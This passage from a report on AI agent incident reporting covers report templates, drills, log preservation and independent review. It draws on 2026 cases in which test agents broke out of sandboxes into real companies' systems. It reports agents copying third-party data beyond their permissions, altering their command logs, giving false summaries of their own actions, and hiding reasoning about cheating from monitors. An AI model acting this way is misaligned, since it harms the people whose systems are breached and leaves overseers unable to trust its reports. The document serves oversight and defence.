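The description should cover only observable behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to leave causes for a separate field. For example, "The agent logged in to the firm's server at 02:10 with a valid password" is an observation, while "the agent tried to escape" and "the agent thought the server was part of the test" are theories about the same event.

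Recording what the agents did separately from why they did it is worth the effort because explanations can change. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on what happened in the Hugging Face break-in but not entirely on the agents' reasons for it. A report describing the event as "agents stealing answers" would have needed rewriting, while a list of logins and commands would still have been correct.

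The initial report should include a suspected cause, labelled as a suspicion, because other companies may have the same weakness. Even the developer can take a long time to find the real cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, the company wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues use this case to show how poorly some causes of AI incidents are understood.

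The OECD form makes it harder than necessary to report that the AI system's role in an incident is unknown. Reporters must choose the role from a menu that has answers such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", but not "unknown". A reporter who doesn't know the role has to choose "other" and explain. The template by Sidhu and colleagues includes "unknown" in its menu.

Lawyers worried about lawsuits may prefer to leave the causes blank. The Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal isn't sure this principle will hold in practice, so a company has some reason for caution. An accurate "unknown" is still safer than a confident guess that turns out to be false.

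### Known, estimated or unknown

Blank fields in a report are ambiguous. For example, a blank field for people harmed could mean that nobody was harmed, that nobody has checked, or that the reporter skipped the question, and the recipient may well read it as zero.

Sidhu and colleagues solve this by putting three boxes next to an entry: known, estimated and unknown. They don't define the terms in detail, so a developer should write its own rules. These would work:

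- *Known* means that a record supports the entry, and the report names the record.
- *Estimated* means that the company has inferred the value. The report gives a range and the method.
- *Unknown* means that the company can't give a useful value yet. The report states whether anyone has looked and when the company expects an answer.

The most important rule is that estimates should include a range and the basis for it. Given only "about 40 files", a regulator has almost no way to judge how wrong the figure could be. The report could instead give "20 to 80 files, based on the amount of data that left the network". The regulator can then see where the figure came from, and someone who knows the server might notice a mistake in the method.

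In their template, the boxes appear only beside dates, numbers of people and economic damage. OpenAI's correction in 2026 suggests that the model's name and version need them too. A company that isn't sure which model was running should be able to say so in the report without delaying it.

Companies could write "unknown" to avoid looking for unwelcome facts. Giving an expected date for each answer helps, because the recipient can ask again then. When an entry changes, the follow-up should show the old value beside the new one and explain the difference. If the developer silently replaces the old value, nobody can tell a correction from an attempt to hide something, and the recipient can't learn which of the developer's methods are unreliable.

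### What an agent writes about itself

After a run, an agent can usually produce a clear, confident summary of what it did. The report should treat this summary as an unverified claim because it could be false, like the OpenAI agent's denial that it had disconnected a program from monitoring.

The agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task, is more useful because the agent writes it before and during its actions. It may reveal a false assumption or an explicit plan. For example, OpenAI's models have written about cheating on a test before they cheated. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect the process that produces the model's actions. They also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A trace that contains no plan to leave the sandbox is therefore weak evidence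 that the agent had none.

Logs are better evidence if the agent couldn't alter them. Some of the July agents altered their command records. The best record of what happened on the bookkeeping firm's server is probably the server's own log, but its reliability depends on whether the agent had administrator rights there. The report should include the source of each important fact and whether the agent could have altered that source.

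An agent's false summary still belongs in the report because it records what the agent wrote and may help to show deception, which matters under the state laws. The entry might read: "The agent wrote in its summary that it opened no files. The network log shows 60 megabytes leaving the server."

If an AI system drafted part of the incident report, the report should name the model and the person who checked the facts.

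### What goes in a restricted annex

Some details would do harm if everyone who handles the report could read them. The clearest example is a working exploit, meaning steps that somebody could repeat against other systems. The OECD form has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, and those steps are useful to attackers as well as investigators. Until the software's maker has fixed the flaw, they belong in an annex with its own list of readers.

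Personal data also needs protection, and activity logs contain a lot of it. A transcript from the bookkeeping firm's server could include tax records. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the report and keeping complete ones for investigators, who might have to examine the most sensitive material at the developer's offices. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data, and among the firm's 31 clients, the description "a dentist with two employees" may identify one person.

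Dangerous content, such as a model's advice on making a weapon, should also go in an annex, along with the name of any employee who reported the problem in confidence. Working passwords should not appear in either the report or the annex. The developer or the victim replaces them, and the report needs to include only the kind of account they opened.

Different recipients need different annexes. The company that makes the sandbox software needs the exploit but doesn't need the list of the firm's files. The firm needs that list and the agent's commands on its server, but not the exploit. The main report should list each annex, the kind of information it holds and who may open it. Otherwise a recipient who doesn't receive an annex may conclude that the developer has no evidence.

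A company could also use a restricted annex to hide material that is merely embarrassing. The Code limits this by allowing redaction only as far as other EU law requires, and the AI Office has its own duty of confidentiality. To decide where a passage belongs, the company can write down the harm that would follow if the wrong person read it. If the only harm is to the company's reputation, the passage belongs in the main report.

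### An initial report and its follow-up

Suppose the agent breaks into the bookkeeping firm's server in the early hours of Tuesday 9 March 2027. The developer voluntarily sends an initial report to NIST's CAISI at 11:00 that day and a follow-up a week later.

| Field | Initial report, 9 March | Follow-up, 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and stage | Case 14, initial | Case 14, first follow-up; one corrected entry |
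| Reporter | Head of security, on a separate phone | No change |
| Dates | Login and first alert at 02:10; on-call lead confirmed it at 02:30 (known) | Agent's last action at 02:31; firm finished changing its passwords at 16:00 on 9 March (known) |
| Model and deployment | Model A, test version 7, in an internal hacking test (known) | Two other runs used version 7; both stayed inside (known, from network logs) |
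| Permissions and tools | Command line, file tools, access to one practice server (known); source of the firm's password (unknown, answer due 12 March) | The agent found the password in a public code archive (known, from network log) |
| What happened | Agent left the sandbox, logged in to the firm's server and copied data (known, from network log) | Agent went through a hosting company's machine and compressed the files before copying them (known, from the firm's server log) |
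| Interpretation | Agent may have mistaken the server for part of the test (estimated) | Still open |
| Harm | About 40 client files copied, range 20 to 80 (estimated from 60 MB of traffic) | Corrected: 212 files, belonging to 31 clients (known, from the firm's server log) |
| Suspected causes | A faulty network rule (estimated); a hidden instruction (unknown) | The network rule (known); no hidden instruction in the stored inputs, but one tool's output is missing (estimated) |
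| Containment | Run stopped at 02:31; anything left on the firm's server (unknown) | Firm found no new accounts or programs (estimated); rule fixed and tested |
| Evidence held | Network log and transcript; agent's summary claims it opened no files | Firm holds its server log, which contradicts the summary |
| Similar events | None known; search not yet started | A near-miss on 22 February involved the same rule |
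| Notifications | Firm, by phone at 03:10 | Hosting company on 10 March; firm told its clients on 12 March |
| Help requested | None | Warn other users of the sandbox software; exploit in a restricted annex |

The corrected entry is the number of files. At 11:00 on the first day, the developer knew only that 60 megabytes had left the server. It assumed a typical file size of 1.5 megabytes and so estimated 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 files. The range of 20 to 80 files came from assuming typical sizes of 3 megabytes and 0.75 megabytes, respectively.

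The true figure was 212, more than five times the estimate and far outside the range. The assumption about file size was fine, but the agent had compressed the files to roughly a fifth of their size, and the developer's range didn't allow for that. Since the report gave the method, CAISSI can see what went wrong and look for the same mistake in other reports that estimate losses from network traffic. The developer can also widen its ranges next time.

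An estimate that low might have led a busy recipient to give the case less attention than it deserved. Early reporting carries that risk, but waiting a week for the right number would have been worse. The firm knew by 03:10 and could change its passwords that day, and the correction came from the firm's own log.

The follow-up leaves open whether the agent mistook the server for part of the test, because the developer never established this. The missing tool output means the developer also can't fully rule out a hidden instruction. If the follow-up had left out these doubts, CAISSI would have counted the case as a clear example of an agent acting without instructions.

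The near-miss of 22 February is probably the most valuable entry in the follow-up. Somebody had to search old records to find it, so it would have been unreasonable to demand it on the first morning.

### Long forms and short ones

The form's length should depend on what the reports are for, and Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus about that. A report could give enough information to work out the cause of an incident, or simply help an authority decide which incidents to investigate. Reports could also be used to find patterns across hundreds of incidents, which requires the same few facts in every report.

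Long forms take a lot of staff time. The developer in the earlier example, with a million agent runs a day, escalated about 1.6 real incidents a day, or roughly 590 a year. If a full report took 20 hours, the reports would take about 11,800 hours a year, the work of about seven people. At two hours each, one person could write them all with time left over. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold difference would matter to any company, and someone also has to read each report. People given a long form at four in the morning also tend to fill it with guesses or put it off.

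Short forms also lose information about which incidents share a cause. If a form has only one free-text box, one developer might write "sandbox misconfiguration" and another "agent accessed third-party server" about the same flaw in the same software, and nobody would connect the two reports. Perset and colleagues prefer menus for many fields because set answers are easier to compare.

Menus can leave out details that engineers need. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by the vehicle misidentifying a stop sign. A simple menu could record both as a collision with physical injury. Menus also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

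If incident reports are machine-readable, the recipient can do much of the classifying, adding categories later and changing them when the technology changes. The developer then has to supply only the facts that nobody else has, such as the version, the permissions and the times. The categories are also more consistent when one trained team applies them instead of a different engineer each time.

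The sensible compromise is to require a few core fields for every incident and more fields, in later reports, for serious ones. The Code already allows for this, because the level of detail depends on the incident's severity. The core fields should include the date, the system and its version, the type of harm, and whether the incident is ongoing, each with an "unknown" option.

Such a core would help only if authorities adopted the same one. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that it seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible. That would be a good basis for common definitions, but the framework makes both the date and the AI system's name optional, so two authorities could follow it and still be unable to tell whether they had received reports of the same incident.

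## Testing the arrangements and checking reports independently

A company has to hold a drill, not just read through its phone list, to find out whether 30 people can use the list at night with chat switched off.

Some companies would not notice an incident, so nobody would report it. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes a test in which CISA staff posed as intruders at two critical infrastructure organisations that had requested it. At one, they took over workstations and gained wider access across the network, and the security team never flagged them. At the other, the team caught and isolated the first attempt. A discussion exercise might not have shown this difference, because it usually begins by telling everyone that there is an incident.

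### A drill, step by step

The developer in the bookkeeping example could run a drill like this:

1. A controller who isn't on the response roster plans it. She tells one executive and one engineer, who watches for real alerts while the drill runs. They agree on a phrase that means "this is a real incident" and ends the drill.
2. At 02:00 on an ordinary weeknight, she cuts off the company login for the 30 people on the roster, without warning. They lose chat, email, video calls and the wiki.
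3. At 02:10 an alert reaches the on-call lead on a backup pager that doesn't use the company login. An agent in a hacking test has connected to an address that may or may not belong to the practice network. The planted logs show that it belongs to a bookkeeping firm, but the lead has to look for this.
4. The controller's colleagues play the firm and the regulator, so that nobody frightens a real one.
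5. The controller writes down when each of five intervals ends.

The pass marks below are invented, but they follow from limits discussed earlier. The first is the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its responders to dismiss an alert or pause the activity. The next two add up to the 15 minutes allowed for telling people inside the company about a severe incident, and the first four add up to the hour allowed for warning the firm.

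| Interval | Ends when | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The lead records that the agent may be outside its limits and pauses the run | 30 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Activation | She dials the first number on her card | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Quorum | Four authenticated people are on the call | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Decision to notify | Somebody calls the firm | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
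| First complete report | Every field due in the initial report has an entry, even if it is "unknown" | 4 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The firm got its call after 99 minutes, 39 minutes late. The delay was entirely due to slow recognition, the stage at which OpenAI also lost most of its time in 2026. The controller's notes suggest that the lead was slow because she lacked information, not because she needed more training. She had found the address in the network log by 02:20, but her trigger was "the agent connected to an address outside its permitted list", and the list was on the wiki, which she couldn't open. She spent the next hour working out from public records who owned the address.

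The main fault was therefore a hidden dependency on the company login, which can be fixed by attaching the permitted list to every alert. The lead also broke the 30-minute rule, which required her to pause the run at 02:40 whether or not she had found the list. An automatic pause would fix that more reliably than reminding her of the rule. The company should then repeat the drill with a different lead, since this one knows the answer.

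The scenario should vary between drills. In some, the alert should have an innocent explanation, or staff will learn to always escalate. In others, the controller could leave chat running, monitor it, and fail anyone who posts the containment plan there. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests rehearsing two serious incidents in the same week. It also asks companies whether their plans cover a supplier's internal test breaking into their systems.

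Passing a few drills is weak evidence that the arrangements work. If they failed on a quarter of nights, the company would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row (0.75¹⁰). The time each step takes is more informative than a run of passes, because it can show a step getting slower before it fails.

After a real incident, the company can also test its repairs. According to the National Law Review, the federal agencies suggest replaying the agent's recorded actions against the strengthened controls. They also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before the developer relies on them. The Vanguard USA sensibly advises using AI attackers only where one that strayed from its task couldn't harm critical systems.

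### CISA's exercises and NIST's workshop

CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia responding to a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. Cisco, which took part, lists OpenAI, Amazon, NVIDIA, the FBI and the NSA among the other participants. The participants looked for ways to share information and for weaknesses in their response plans. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook, and it tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators, as described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

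These were *tabletop exercises*, in which people talk through a scenario. They can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to make a call, but they can't show whether anyone answers at 02:30. The first exercise also covered only incidents that endanger an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information on them. An incident in which an agent breaks into a third party's server but leaves the developer's own systems intact fits that scope poorly.

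NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 came closer to the problems of that summer. More than 400 people took part, and NIST summarised their views in Internal Report 8621. ExecutiveGov describes several findings that bear on drills and evidence:

- Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services. Responders may have to cut off its permissions instead.
- Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the records that an investigator needs, so contracts should include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence.
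- Organisations should hold tabletop exercises that involve failures of AI agents.

IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) includes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In *Incident response preparation AI systems* (2026), Robert Saul, who runs incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud business, recommends drawing up one decision tree for containment in advance. The tree would set out what the company can isolate without breaking its service, and the consequences of doing nothing. A drill could test the tree by having the incident lead follow it.

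The workshop gathered opinions and didn't test anything, so its findings are best read as a list of experienced people's concerns. NIST plans to update its guides to incident response and log management and to set up a community for exchanging lessons. MeriTalk notes that NIST set no deadlines for these plans.

### Evidence that has to survive

A drill can show that a company produces a report on time, but somebody still has to be able to check whether a report is true. According to the National Law Review, the Key Practices recommend preserving the following, as far as an investigation needs it:

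| Evidence | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped logs of actions, tool calls and reasoning | Rebuild the order of events |
| Model weights and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Run the exact model again and look for when the behaviour first appeared |
| The test environment | Put the model back in the same circumstances |
| Sandbox and network logs | Compare the agent's account with an independent record |
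| Rejected actions and tool calls | See what the agent tried and failed to do |

Logs should include rejected actions, which are easy to discard because nothing came of them. If an agent tried 40 forbidden addresses before one worked, a log of only successful connections would make the break-in look like a single accident.

The logs also have to be tamper-resistant. SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had altered its files, or could only say that it had found no sign of alteration. One way to get proof is a *hash chain*. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code, and a small change to the text gives a completely different code. Each log entry gets the code

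*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

so that it depends on every entry before it. If someone later changes entry 500, the codes from 500 onwards no longer match. The company sends the latest code to an outside party every hour, and anyone with the log can then recompute the chain and compare.

A matching hash shows that nobody changed an entry after the hash left the company, but not that the entry was true when the system wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved the command records that agents falsified in July. A checker therefore needs a second record from a system that the agent didn't control. The TechRadar piece points to the records of login services and access tokens, which the agencies' list of layers to monitor leaves out.

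Developers also have to keep logs long enough to check incidents that are found or confirmed months later. Anthropic found an incident from January only in August, and Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's breaches. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have nothing left to check in either case. Storage is fairly cheap. If a developer runs a million agents a day and each leaves 2 megabytes of logs, keeping eight months of them means storing about 480 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, that would cost $9,600 a month.

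Privacy is the harder problem, because many privacy laws require *data minimisation*, which means keeping no more personal data than a purpose needs. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw the same conflict between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. An article by lawyers in the National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile the agencies' advice with their retention schedules, privacy duties and litigation holds (orders to keep material for a lawsuit) before an incident occurs.

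A developer could keep times, commands and rejected actions for eight months but delete the full text of prompts and outputs after, say, 60 days, unless an alert puts them on hold. But if an incident were found after five months, the remaining record would show what was done without the reasoning behind it. Risky tests that involve no customers raise few privacy concerns, so the developer should keep everything from them.

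### Why a developer shouldn't certify its own account

The developer reaches the evidence first and understands the system best, so it has to take part in any investigation. But it also has to think about investors, product launches and possible lawsuits, and a tidy early explanation helps with all of them. Once a company has announced a cause, its staff have a reason to interpret later evidence as supporting that explanation.

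The developer could preserve the evidence and describe what it observed. An outside evaluator with access to the same evidence would test the developer's explanation and record any disagreement. Officials would decide how to respond, such as whether to warn other companies or halt access to a model, because technical skill doesn't give anyone the authority to decide which risks the public should accept. For a serious incident, the evaluator might start within a day and officials might have a first assessment within two days. Nobody has tried this at that speed, and it would require choosing the evaluator beforehand.

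*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that outside investigations should be compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

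Kara would also extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent is acting, and plan repairs that somebody later checks. In return, governments would try out *safe harbours*, which give a company some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Of these measures, preserving data matters most for outside review, because investigators can do little once the logs are gone.

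METR has similarly argued for investigating why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the proposal, though its policy is not to take payment from developers for such assessments.

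### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also used outside checks. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR and Redwood Research wrote a separate report. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

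Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of their work. Their first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps. On that visit they also corrected a misreading of their own. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts was so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

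Besides setting the scope, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the team's private report had more than 100. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The team admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

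Some people wanted more scrutiny. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US plane crashes, and for a law if OpenAI wouldn't grant them. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but would not act as a regulator.

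The review was still worth having. The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked, and readers know this because the investigators published their own account.

### Irregular's postmortem

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for developers, ran the evaluations in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems. It investigated itself and published the result on 14 August.

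Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains one mechanism well. Engineers had invented a company name for a test, and it matched a real web address. Internet access was on by mistake, so in "a handful of cases" models attacked the real company. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, but it gives no total. In its first search of its own records, Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Those totals let readers work out the rate, about one in 23,500.

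In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that Irregular's postmortem gives no dates, doesn't name who is responsible for the repairs, and contains nothing an outside reader could prove false. He also offers three explanations for the matching name: a careless check, an obscure website, or an address registered after the test was designed. Checking names again before each run, one of Irregular's main remedies, would fix only the last of these.

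Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward sees a contradiction between calling the cases a single issue and linking internet access to many incidents, but the second remark could include incidents at other organisations. The Record reports that the post doesn't say whether Irregular's victims had been told, but the version on Irregular's website says they had, without giving dates or names.

The clearest problem concerns Google. Irregular wrote in its post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". A week earlier, a spokesperson had declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public on 18 September, five weeks after the post, although Irregular had told the affected developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs,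 one issue, seven weeks apart*). An outside reviewer with the customer list would have quickly noticed that Google was missing.

By November, chief executive Dan Lahav was blaming human error and time pressure, but he had still disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He said the company had fixed the fault on the day "everything happened", presumably meaning the day of discovery, since some of the breaches date from April and May.

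The UK's AI Security Institute had incidents in its own tests that summer and reported them better. According to The Record, the institute named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times of detection and promised an independent review. An organization can therefore make its own report checkable if it wants to, but it still chooses the wording. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, call Anthropic's statement more candid than most but object to its description of a model as "willing" to do harm, which they think could mislead or alarm people.

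### Objections to outside review

Companies worry about sharing transcripts, which can reveal trade secrets and working attacks. At OpenAI, the investigators worked on site, and the company could redact their report. They had agreed to open the report with a statement of whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge. This seems a good arrangement, because readers at least learn that something was withheld. Irregular suggests agreeing on a framework for sharing transcripts before anyone needs them.

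Legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court, is more awkward, and the Key Practices don't mention it. The National Law Review article advises putting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which protects the company but may also keep the findings from everyone else. In US law, privilege generally covers what a client and lawyer tell each other but not the underlying facts, so a company could hand over its logs and timeline and withhold its lawyers' advice. GovAI's safe harbours would give companies less reason for secrecy, though a pilot would have to test whether companies trust them.

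Outside review also costs money. Wijk and colleagues used three people's time and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The TechRadar piece counts more than 80 incidents of unauthorised action by agents in training or testing. At the same price, reviewing all of them would cost about $32 million in computing. The companies could afford that, but few people are qualified to do the work. METR's answer is to log every incident and investigate only the most serious in depth.

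Finally, outside review might slow the response. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposes narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. Containment doesn't have to wait for either. Wijk and colleagues worked while OpenAI's investigation was still under way, and the main burden they placed on it was probably the time staff spent answering questions and collecting data.

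### Signs that an outsider can look for

An outsider can't watch the on-call lead at 02:30, but can look for these signs:

- The company publishes its drill times, including the failures and what it changed afterwards.
- A person answers a test message to its public incident contact within the time it promises.
- Its incident reports give totals, dates of detection and awareness, exact model versions and an owner for each repair.
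- Follow-up reports show corrected figures beside the old ones.
- It reports near-misses. A large developer that never has any is probably not looking.
- Victims confirm that they heard from the company before they read about the incident in the news.
- An outside reviewer had access to the original records and states who set the scope and what the company withheld.
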